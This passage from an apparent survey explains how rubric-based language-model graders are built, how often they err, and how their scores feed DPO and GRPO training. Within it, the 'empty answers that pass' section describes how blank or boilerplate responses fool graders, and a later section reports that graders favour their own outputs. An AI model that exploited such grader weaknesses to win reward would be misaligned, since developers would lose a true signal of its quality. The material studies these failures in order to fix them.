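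With this bank of criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, 0.3 points below its score with expert rubrics and 23.8 points above its score with rubrics it wrote itself. Five graders averaged 80.6% with the same bank, so the benefit was not specific to the model used in training.

This result does not show that models can work out experts' criteria unaided. The method needs no human-written rubrics, but it was trained on about 36,600 preference examples from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human judgements. The self-written rubrics in the comparison were written from the prompt alone. RubricBench also took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long word sequences with the benchmarks, but the method could still have learned the same annotators' preferences from the remaining examples.

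The criteria in the bank may also be fitted to the kind of pair RubricBench contains. A single criterion per prompt was enough to score 81.5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that one decisive requirement often separates close responses. But coding and science make up nearly half of the pairs, while criteria classed under those subjects account for only 34 of about 45,700 selections. General criteria must therefore be deciding most of the technical pairs. Because RubricBench favours pairs whose worse response is long or showy, a general criterion against unrequested material could work well there but much less well elsewhere.

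The learned criteria and the expert rubrics had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Only the learned criteria were right on 152 pairs, and only the expert rubrics on 155. In one pair, the user wanted a model to polish a personal statement for graduate school. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the revised text, because none of them covered whether the response did the task. For the same reason, they sometimes favoured well-formatted code that did not work.

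The learned criteria still do worse than expert rubrics on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5%. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a shortage of refusals in the training data. On the safety questions of another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the grader scored 72.4% with the learned criteria and 83.3% with no criteria.

### When a rubric makes the grader worse

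The clearest case of model-written rubrics making a judge less accurate comes from Shen and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench and PPE. Criteria written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench and from 67.1% to 55.2% on PPE. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy fell by 16 points on JudgeBench and 10 on PPE. Even when Llama saw sample responses before writing its criteria, its accuracy on both sets was slightly lower than without a rubric.

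A rubric with no useful information should pick the better of two answers about 50% of the time. A score of 42.9% suggests that the criteria favoured the wrong answer. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because an answer wins only if its total is higher, and vague criteria often give both answers the same total.

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter graders and tested them on pairs of responses in which the worse one had the more attractive style. To see how much individual rubrics help or mislead, they measured how a rubric written by the grader's own base model changed the probability that the grader gave to the correct choice in each pair. Most rubrics barely changed that probability.

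They then sampled five rubrics per pair, had GPT-5 rate them, and kept 300 pairs that had both a good rubric and a poor one.

| Rubric | Grader based on Tulu 3 | Grader based on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The graders were clearly using the rubrics, but the average effect was small because large gains and losses largely offset each other. GPT-5's ratings make the contrast somewhat sharper than it would be in practice, because it judged each rubric partly by how well it separated the preferred response from the rejected one, and a developer with a new request doesn't have those preference labels.

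Kawabata and Sugawara use labelled preferences to train one model to write helpful rubrics and another to ignore misleading ones. Across four benchmarks, this raised the average score from 55.0% to 58.3% for the Tulu grader and from 74.7% to 78.5% for the Qwen grader. The Qwen grader then did as well as it had with rubrics from a model four times its size, while the Tulu grader was still 12 points below its score with a larger model's rubrics.

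### Research papers, finance and medicine

Expert rubrics are especially expensive for specialised work. PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research, needs a separate rubric for each paper. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) convert such rubrics into checklists to evaluate model-written versions. They consider a rubric necessary because a grader that compares the paper directly with the code is prone to hallucination.

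*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) sets out measures for rubrics of this kind. One counts a generated criterion as correct if its text has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that of an expert criterion. It deliberately avoids using a language model to decide, which makes it easy to repeat. But it could count a wrong criterion as correct, because "uses a learning rate of 0.1" and "uses a learning rate of 0.01" are nearly identical as text, and only one of them would describe a faithful reproduction.

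Comparing how rubrics rank responses avoids the problem of differences in wording. For each of 700 queries, 300 of them medical, *GenRubric* (2026) checks whether generated and expert rubrics rank responses from eight models in the same order. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) refines rubrics by sampling several, keeping the one that best separates responses, then adding missed requirements and removing shallow ones. Across five benchmarks, including clinical tasks, scores from its rubrics agreed with expert-rubric scores 9% better than those from the best rival method did. A model trained on its rubrics also did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained with Recursive Rubric Decomposition. Refinement therefore helps in medicine, but these comparisons with other generators don't establish that the rubrics rank answers as well as physicians' own.

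Agreement with an expert rubric is less useful as a goal when that rubric is flawed. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports that its generated rubrics agreed best with expert scoring on two finance benchmarks, but a rival method did as well or slightly better on a third. The expert rubrics for that benchmark list many facts that the queries do not request, which favours generated rubrics that reward long lists.

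### Agreement between models

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi introduce GER-Eval, which tests whether models can write their own criteria and then score with them. They found that models reliably wrote clear criteria that suited the task, and that each model could apply the criteria it had written. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, the criteria were much less consistent across models, which casts doubt on the common practice of generating a rubric once and using it with any grader.

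The learned bank in *Support Vector Rubrics* is a counterexample, since it worked well with five graders. Criteria can therefore transfer between graders, but a developer should test them with the grader that will use them. Consistency within one model is also weak evidence of quality, because a model that omits steps from the tour rubric may well overlook them again when it grades.

### Common defects

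*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFT, a classification of nine ways a rubric can fail. The examples here illustrate them with the walking tour.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The route is pleasant" |
| No basis for checking | "The opening times are correct", with no times supplied |
| Several requirements in one | "Includes seats, toilets and a map" |
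| Missing criterion | No item about steps |
| Misaligned criterion | "Describes the city's nightlife" |
| Excessive rigidity | "Starts at the cathedral" |
| Redundancy | One item for rests and another for breaks |
| Easy to game | "Uses the word 'accessible'" |
| Wrong weights | More points for a café than for a step-free route |

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies this kind of list to medical benchmarks. Its list includes "low signal", which means that a rubric gives nearly equal scores to responses of very different quality.

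Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, producing 720 faulty versions, to find measurable signs of each defect. They computed 17 measures, such as the number of criteria and how many members of a simulated expert panel considered each one essential. A simple classifier used the changes in these measures to identify which of eight defects they had introduced, and was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model that read the rubrics. The language model recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

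The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it had measurements from the undamaged original of every rubric, which a developer with a newly generated rubric would not have. The language model's results are still a reason not to trust a model's opinion on whether a rubric looks good.

Expert rubrics had defects too. In 10 of 48, criteria that the panel thought less essential tended to carry more points, so a response could fail an important requirement and still score well. The panel consisted of five expert profiles played by GPT-5.5, so human specialists might agree with the original weights in some of these cases.

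### Can any finite rubric be enough?

A theorem in *CARMO* by Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) appears to set a limit on every fixed rubric. Take the set of all prompt–response pairs, with a probability for each pair. Let *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ be any finite list of criteria, each of which assigns a number to every pair. Then there is a true reward *R*, which varies between pairs, such that

min E[(*R* − Σ *α_i c_i* − *β*)²] = Var(*R*),

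where the minimum is over all weights *α_i* and constants *β*. In other words, no weighted sum of the criteria predicts *R* better than simply guessing its average.

The proof treats rewards and criteria as vectors. The *n* criteria and a constant span at most *n* + 1 dimensions, so a larger space contains a reward *R* at right angles to all of them. For example, suppose the only criterion is whether a tour has rest breaks, and tours with breaks, steps, both or neither are equally common. If the visitors care only about steps, the criterion has zero correlation with what they want.

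The theorem holds only if the number of possible responses is large enough. If only two responses were possible and one criterion distinguished them, that criterion could predict any reward perfectly. Real tasks allow so many responses that this exception hardly matters.

Restricting the rubric to weighted sums matters more. Suppose a tour is good when it has a café stop or a picnic but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither criterion correlates with quality, nor does any weighted sum of the two, but a grader that checked for exactly one of them would always be right.

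The theorem also shows only that some missed objective exists, possibly one that nobody has. It does not imply that a given rubric misses most objectives, or the one a developer cares about. Chen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from it, that the probability of a fixed rubric staying aligned approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. This does not follow, because the theorem has no probability distribution over objectives. Gupta and colleagues themselves present their results as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of how they perform in practice.

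They nevertheless use the theorem to argue for writing new criteria for each prompt, which is doubtful because their criteria are already functions of both the prompt and the response. One such function is "The response meets the third item in the rubric for its prompt." If no rubric has more than *n* items, *n* such functions cover every prompt, and the theorem applies to them too. It even applies to an expert's overall score, treated as a single criterion.

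A prompt-specific rubric can still be much better than a fixed one, but only if its writer knows something about what people want in a response to that prompt. On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B did far better with criteria selected from a fixed bank shaped by human preferences than with new rubrics it wrote for each prompt.

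## Errors graders make when they apply a rubric

Good criteria help only if the grader applies them correctly. Graders made mistakes on RubricBench even with expert rubrics. To find the causes of such errors, researchers take a fixed set of responses, ask people to mark each criterion as met or not met, and compare the grader's verdicts with those marks. Because the responses are fixed, they cannot adapt to the grader as they would in training.

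### Error rates and agreement

Suppose people have marked 100 criteria for a batch of walking tours, and a grader then marks the same ones.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly met | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Truly unmet | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The grader's true-positive rate is 78/80, or 97.5%, and its false-positive rate is 12/20, or 60%. Its *agreement*, the share of its verdicts that match people's, is 86%, even though it accepts most of the unmet criteria. For example, it would probably give a tour with no step-free route credit for having one.

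The 86% agreement is high mainly because most of the criteria are met. A grader that accepted everything would reach 80%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance. People mark 80% of the criteria as met and the grader accepts 90%, so two unrelated sets of marks with those proportions would agree 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74% of the time. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found the same effect among physicians, who agreed often when nearly all of a weak model's answers were wrong, but whose chance-corrected agreement was lower.

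Papers on rubric grading also use two other measures. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of unmet criteria that the grader rejects. For the walking tours, it is 69%. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which are 0.92 and 0.53 here, so macro-F1 is 0.73. Each F1 score combines the share of the grader's verdicts of that type that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, explains that averaging the two scores gives both verdicts equal influence.

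### Correcting an observed pass rate

The grader in the example reports that 90% of the criteria are met, when the true figure is 80%. If its error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true figure. Let *p* be the share the grader accepts, *θ* the share truly met, and TPR and FPR the two error rates. Then

*p* = *θ* × TPR + (1 − *θ*) × FPR, so *θ* = (*p* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the walking tours, the formula gives (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.975 − 0.60) = 0.80. Rogan and Gladen published it in a 1978 paper on medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed using it for language-model graders.

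The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates. The 60% in the example rests on only 20 unmet criteria. The corrected figure would be 84% if the real rate were 50%, and 73% if it were 70%. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a classifier judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of statements in Google's AI summaries on medical questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 46.1% to 48.2%. After a correction based on 100 statements that people had checked, the estimate rose to 56.7% and the interval widened to 45.3% to 68.6%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labelled negatives, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

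The formula also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the new responses as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption for its correction, which applies error rates measured on 164 pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs. The assumption can fail badly when the responses come from different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates, which is the divisor in the formula. On biology questions, one grader had a gap of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model is more accurate.

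In the walking-tour example, suppose a second policy meets only 70% of the criteria but describes its routes so plausibly that the grader accepts 90% of the unmet ones. The grader then accepts about 95% overall, and correcting that figure with the old rates gives 94%, so the worse policy appears far better. The same can happen when one policy changes during training.

### Accuracy criterion by criterion

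HealthBench includes 29,511 responses that physicians marked on 34 criteria shared across many conversations. HealthBench reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 against the physicians' marks. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on 3,000 of the responses and got 0.707. The walking tour grader would score slightly higher than this, so a macro-F1 of 0.71 does not rule out a high false-positive rate.

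Newer graders do better on a related test. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians marked each response, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The table compares six of the nine grader settings against 997 settled labels. The last column shows how far, on average, the grader's scores for whole responses were from the correct scores, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

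| Grader | Macro-F1 | Average error in score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 | −0.130 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | −0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | −0.192 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.219 |

The two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro-F1 of 0.756. The graders' scores can't be compared directly with these figures, because they measure agreement with settled labels, which contain fewer slips than one physician's marks. Against the same labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, although their own marks helped determine those labels. The best graders therefore seem close to a single physician, but probably not above one.

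Experts agree much more closely on some other tasks. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) collects criteria for professional reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. A typical item asks whether a report states that breaking a liquidity policy could harm a fund's credit rating. Experts who marked 1,127 such items reached a kappa of 0.912, but the best of more than 40 model graders had a macro-F1 of only 0.792. Disagreement among experts therefore explains little of the graders' errors.

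*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on difficult verdicts about whether responses follow instructions. Four models marked each response on its whole list of criteria, and the team discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then marked the remaining criteria one at a time. The items with unanimous verdicts formed an easy set of 2,034. For the others, two reasoning models reviewed the arguments, and the items on which those two agreed formed a hard set of 1,452.

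GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one, where guessing would score 50%. Newer models did better on the hard set. GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models used to settle the labels. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85% of them, so differences between the top graders may partly reflect errors in the labels. Graders should also make fewer errors in everyday use than these figures suggest, because the set leaves out the criteria on which all the models immediately agreed.

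Some criteria are harder to apply than others. In RubricEval, graders were relatively poor at judging whether a response kept to its assigned role, stayed on topic or had the right format. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two graders marked research reports. They disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis, but only 14–15% of those about listing items or covering a point in depth.

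The evidence on negative criteria is mixed. Li and colleagues suspected that graders mark them badly, but in *MedRealMM* (2026) GPT-5 agreed with physicians more on negative criteria than on positive ones (chance-corrected agreement of 0.92 versus 0.77). How well graders do may depend on the type of error, since it is probably easier to see that a response does not recommend a dangerous drug than to decide whether it "fails to give accurate information".

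A grader's accuracy also depends on the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight graders on five clinical tasks, and none matched the level of agreement between physicians on all five. Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on two tasks, but on a set of landmark diagnostic cases it agreed with physicians less than a third of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

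Accurate verdicts do not guarantee that a grader can rank responses. If nearly every legal answer names the relevant statute, a grader can be accurate on that item by always marking it as met. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) compared three automatic graders with practising lawyers. When the graders ranked several answers to the same task on one checklist item, their average correlation with the lawyers' ranking was at most 0.07. One grader was a product of the company that ran the study, and another was a small 8-billion-parameter model, so stronger graders might do better.

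### Leniency and strictness

Graders have a reputation for leniency. In a test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash scored responses an average of 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Leniency can have serious consequences when failures are rare. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. When such a grader finds no failures, the true failure rate remains largely unknown.

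But all nine settings in *JHealthBench-L* were too strict, and GPT-6.1-Sol was the strictest. ProfBench reports both lenient and strict graders. Llama 3.1 405B accepted too many criteria, by 6 to 12 percentage points depending on which model wrote the report, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning accepted too few, by 8 to 11 points.

A likely reason is that criteria seldom say how much evidence is enough. One grader may accept "a leisurely pace" as a rest break, while another requires times and places. HealthBench's grading prompt, which Hisada and colleagues translated and reused, also favours strictness because it tells the grader to reject a criterion if any part of it is unmet.

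Graders' scores seem to differ less when they mark each criterion separately and explain each verdict. Pan and colleagues had three graders score the same responses. When the graders marked the whole list at once without explanations, the scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. With separate verdicts and explanations, the range narrowed to 62–74%. The strictness of GPT-6.1-Sol shows that a stronger model does not necessarily set a better threshold.

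### Length and formatting

Graders err when they reward length or polish that adds nothing. A longer response may still deserve a higher score, because it has room to meet more criteria. Rubrics with good criteria seem to limit this error, judging by the gains from expert rubrics on RubricBench.

Wang and colleagues changed GPT-5's verbosity setting and had a grader score the resulting reports. Reports about a third longer than the default scored 1.1 points higher, and reports about a third shorter scored 3.0 points lower. These effects are small, and people did not mark the new reports, so some of the difference may reflect real differences in quality.

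Graders can fail to notice when a response is too long. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, the grader recognised 70% of responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, so a rubric item that penalises padding may have little effect. Graders also misjudge format requirements. In RubricEval, GPT-4o judged only 67% of them correctly. A program can check many of these requirements, such as the number of headings, more reliably. There is little evidence that stronger models or more reasoning make rubric graders less influenced by attractive formatting.

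### Order effects

A grader that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first or last. One remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and count contradictory results as a tie. Grading one response at a time against a rubric avoids the problem.

Order can still matter within the rubric. If a criterion offers several levels, such as poor, adequate and good, the grader may favour a level because of its position in the list. Autorubric shuffles the levels and ties each score to its label, so a level earns the same points wherever it appears. When a grader marks a whole checklist at once, earlier items may influence later ones. Using yes-or-no criteria and grading each in a separate request leaves little room for either effect. It is less clear whether reasoning or a stronger model helps. Rao and Callison-Burch tested graders from three model families and found no single set of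 safeguards that worked best for all of them.

### Self-preference under objective criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether self-preference persists when criteria leave no room for taste. It used requirements that a program can check, such as the instruction "no commas" or tests that computer code had to pass. Twelve models wrote responses and then graded all of them without running the checks. For each grader, the team divided the false-positive rate on the grader's own responses by its average false-positive rate on responses from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

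On the coding tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is large partly because it made very few errors on other models' code, so it gave far fewer undeserved passes than the ratio suggests. On the simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1.

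Strong models may also make subtler mistakes that any grader would miss, so the team compared responses of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and it fell to zero only in the easiest. This may be because a model that misunderstands a problem while writing code misunderstands it again while grading. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference rises with a model's ability to recognise its own output.

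Models also favor their own answers when physicians wrote the criteria. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9, while Llama models did not favor themselves. These figures were measured against a majority vote of five other graders or related models, not against physicians' judgments.

Self-preference was much weaker when graders checked itemised criteria than when they chose the better of two responses, but no weaker than when they gave a single score based on the same requirements. More reasoning did not reduce the bias on the simple instructions, and ProfBench suggests that it can make the bias worse. Wang and colleagues measured how unevenly each grader treated reports from three models. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the most and least favoured model grew from 1.8 points at low reasoning effort to 5.0 at high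 effort, mainly because it scored reports by o3, another OpenAI model, more generously. A panel of different graders reduces self-preference but does not remove it.

Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to prevent the bias either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing the model's identity reduced the bias by about 8%. Seven of eight graders also remained biased when the researchers removed the rubric.

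Self-preference can also enter through the criteria. Wang and colleagues criticise a research-report benchmark for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference reports. The same model then scored more than 97% of the maximum. An unbiased grader would not correct this, because the rubric itself is based on one model's standard for a good report.

### Sensitivity to wording

A small change to a criterion can alter what counts as meeting it. "The plan names places to rest, such as benches and cafés" might require both or just one. HealthBench's grading prompt settles this case with an instruction that a response need not include every example after "such as", but it cannot fix a criterion that contradicts itself. One HealthBench item awards 10 points if a response "incorrectly states" that a herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines, although that statement is correct. Another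 item penalises a response that "Uses heavily technical terms like." without naming any terms after "like".

Hisada and colleagues graded the same responses with machine-translated criteria and with versions that physicians had adapted to Japan. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria that the physicians had altered. Regrading with the same criteria changed 7.3% of verdicts, so the new text accounts for roughly 10 percentage points. The effect of wording alone is smaller, because many of the new criteria also had different content, such as Japanese emergency numbers.

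The changes largely cancelled out in the totals. Models' average scores rose by only 0.027, and their ranking stayed similar. A benchmark can tolerate this, but a training method that compares a few responses to one prompt has fewer verdicts, so errors are less likely to cancel out.

Splitting a criterion into single requirements and defining terms such as "regular" both remove some ambiguity. Extra reasoning may help the grader notice an odd phrase, but the grader may still not read it as the rubric's writer intended. In one test, reasoning slightly lowered Qwen3.8-27B's agreement with the settled labels, although the test did not isolate the effect of wording.

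### Interference between criteria

Developers often save money by asking the grader to mark a whole checklist in one request. The grader may then overlook an item, or give too much credit on one item because the response did well on another. For example, a walking tour with excellent historical notes might get credit for listing public toilets even though it never mentions them.

Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches. The figures are balanced accuracies on a sample from both the easy and hard sets.

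| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, no explanation | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole list, with explanations | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion at a time, no explanation | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion at a time, with explanations | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Grading each criterion separately looks clearly better than marking the whole list at once, but RubricEval's design favours it. Its items were chosen because models disagreed on them when marking whole lists, and the labels for its easy set come from separate grading. The advantage is probably smaller on ordinary criteria. This objection applies less to the benefit of explanations, which appears with both methods.

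Grading a 20-item rubric one item at a time takes 20 requests for each response, and training may involve many thousands of responses. Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when graders marked items this way. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a grader to explain away failures in its own responses.

### Empty answers that pass

Graders can accept responses that have no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave graders a question, the correct reference answer and a response to compare with it. The responses were single punctuation marks, a blank space, or generic openings such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", so every acceptance was a false positive.

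GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 54% of a set of school arithmetic questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for 58% of a set of harder mathematics problems. Averaged over ten such responses and five datasets, the acceptance rates were 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 67% for Qwen2.5-72B. On ordinary responses, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people (kappas of 0.90 and 0.88), so validating them only on such responses would not have revealed these errors.

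The cause is uncertain, but a grader that sees the question may solve the problem itself and then compare its own solution with the reference. When the researchers removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on the arithmetic questions fell from 88% to zero. Removing the question helped much less on general reasoning questions, and it is less suitable for open-ended work, where the grader needs the question to interpret the response.

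Larger graders did not consistently make fewer false-positive errors. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions had low false-positive rates and good agreement, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions accepted more empty answers. Using written reasoning and a vote over five attempts lowered the 72-billion model's average false-positive rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 13% to 40%.

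Targeted training worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. It accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and its agreement with people was as high as GPT-4o's.

These graders date from 2024 and 2025, and they compared answers with a reference instead of applying a rubric. A response containing only a colon should be less likely to pass a specific criterion, such as "The plan names a place to sit at least every 15 minutes", because the grader has to find the places. Vague criteria offer less protection, as do negative criteria that an empty response never violates. Developers can test for this error with little effort by including a few empty responses when they validate a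 grader.

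## From verdicts to a score and a training signal

A grader that marks a rubric produces a row of verdicts, but training needs a single number for each response. Suppose a rubric for the walking tour gives rest breaks a weight of 5, a step-free route 3, a timetable 2 and steep stairs −4. Gunjal and colleagues combine verdicts with a weighted average:

*r* = Σ *w_j c_j* / Σ *w_j*

Here *w_j* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c_j* is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Errors are phrased positively, so the −4 for steep stairs becomes +4 for "The tour avoids steep stairs", and the weights add up to 14. A tour with rest breaks, a timetable and no steep stairs, but with a few steps on the way into the cathedral, scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or 0.79. If the grader wrongly credits it with a step-free route, the score rises to 14/14, the same as for a tour that a wheelchair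 user could follow from start to finish.

Rao and Callison-Burch keep the negative weight instead. They subtract 4 points if the tour has steep stairs, divide by the positive weights only, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. The same tour then scores 7/10. An empty response has no steep stairs, so it scores 4/14 under the first formula and 0 under the second. But clipping also hides differences. A tour with a timetable and steep stairs comes to −2/10, which becomes 0, the same score as an empty response.

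As in the childbirth rubric, a criterion's wording can conflict with the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues state that their error items are phrased positively, but they instruct the rubric writer to begin such items with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". One item in their sample medical rubric reads "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. Since they give such items a weight of +0.9, a grader that took this one literally would reward a response for leaving out the warning.

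### Other ways to combine verdicts

Grading each criterion separately multiplies the number of grading requests during training. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt, and their rubrics average 7.5 items, so separate grading would take about 120 requests per prompt, instead of 16 with one request per response.

A developer can also skip the sum and have the grader read all the criteria with their importance labels, then give the response one overall mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. A weighted sum lets strengths make up for any fault. For example, a tour up a steep staircase with rests and a timetable scores 7/14, the same as a step-free tour with neither. A grader giving an overall mark can treat the staircase as disqualifying, but the developer can no longer see which verdict was wrong or recalculate the score with different weights.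 A ten-point scale also produces many ties.

Absolute scores require the grader to apply the same standard across many separate requests. Comparing two responses side by side avoids this, but comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, and the better response in a pair may still be unsafe. Two absolute scores can be turned into a preference, as Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, but a single comparison can't be turned into absolute scores.

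A program can check some items without a language model, such as whether a timetable gives a time for every stop. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write such a program only when the model was highly confident that code could check the item exactly. They averaged the program's result, 0 or 100, with the grader's score. The two scores can disagree sharply. When a user asked for a greeting in Spanish, one response jumbled several languages and stray symbols, and the program gave it 100 while the grader gave it 0.

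The combination helped slightly in training. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, the trained policy met all the constraints 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.8% without programs and 73.6% with programs alone. But when the team started from a model without prior instruction training, leaving out the programs gave better results on most measures.

### Training on preference pairs

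One way to train on scores uses only their order. The developer samples two responses to a prompt, calls the higher-scoring one *y*⁺ and the other *y*⁻, and applies direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ(*β* [log(*π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻))])

where *π*(*y*) is the probability that the policy writes *y*, *π*₀(*y*) is the same probability before training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant *β* controls how closely training keeps the policy to its starting point. Minimising the expression makes *y*⁺ more likely relative to *y*⁻ than it was at the start.

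Suppose the tour that scored 11/14 is tour A, and a second tour, B, has rest breaks, a step-free route and no steep stairs but lacks a timetable. Tour B scores 12/14 and becomes the preferred response. If the grader wrongly credits tour A with a step-free route, tour A becomes the preferred response instead, and training pushes the policy towards the less accessible tour.

DPO ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so a pair scored 12 and 11 counts the same as a pair scored 12 and 2. Viswanathan and colleagues address this by keeping only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion. This removes many close calls, but not pairs whose large difference is itself a grading error.

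### Training with GRPO

GRPO uses the scores themselves. Each of the *G* responses in a group receives an *advantage*, which measures how far its score lies above or below the group's average:

*A_i* = (*R_i* − mean(*R*₁, …, *R_G*)) / std(*R*₁, …, *R_G*)

Here *R_i* is the score of response *i*, and std is the standard deviation. The table includes tours A and B and two others. The last two columns show what happens if the grader wrongly credits tour A with a step-free route.

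| Tour | Criteria met | Score | Advantage | Score with error | Advantage with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rests, timetable, no steep stairs | 11/14 | +0.78 | 14/14 | +1.27 |
| B | Rests, step-free, no steep stairs | 12/14 | +1.18 | 12/14 | +0.67 |
| C | Rests, timetable | 7/14 | −0.78 | 7/14 | −0.82 |
| D | Timetable, no steep stairs | 6/14 | −1.18 | 6/14 | −1.12 |

With the correct scores, the mean is 9/14 and the standard deviation is 2.55/14, so tour A's advantage would be (11 − 9)/2.55 = 0.78. The single false credit makes tour A the most strongly reinforced response. It also cuts tour B's advantage by more than 40%, even though the grader scored tour B correctly.

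Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Let *ρ* be the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) under the updated policy, divided by its probability when the response was written. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(*ρA_i*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A_i*) − *β D*_KL

The clip function limits *ρ* to a narrow range, so one batch of responses cannot change the policy too much. The term *D*_KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference version, usually the starting model. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, so Tour A's sentence about the cathedral steps gets as much reinforcement as its sentence about benches.

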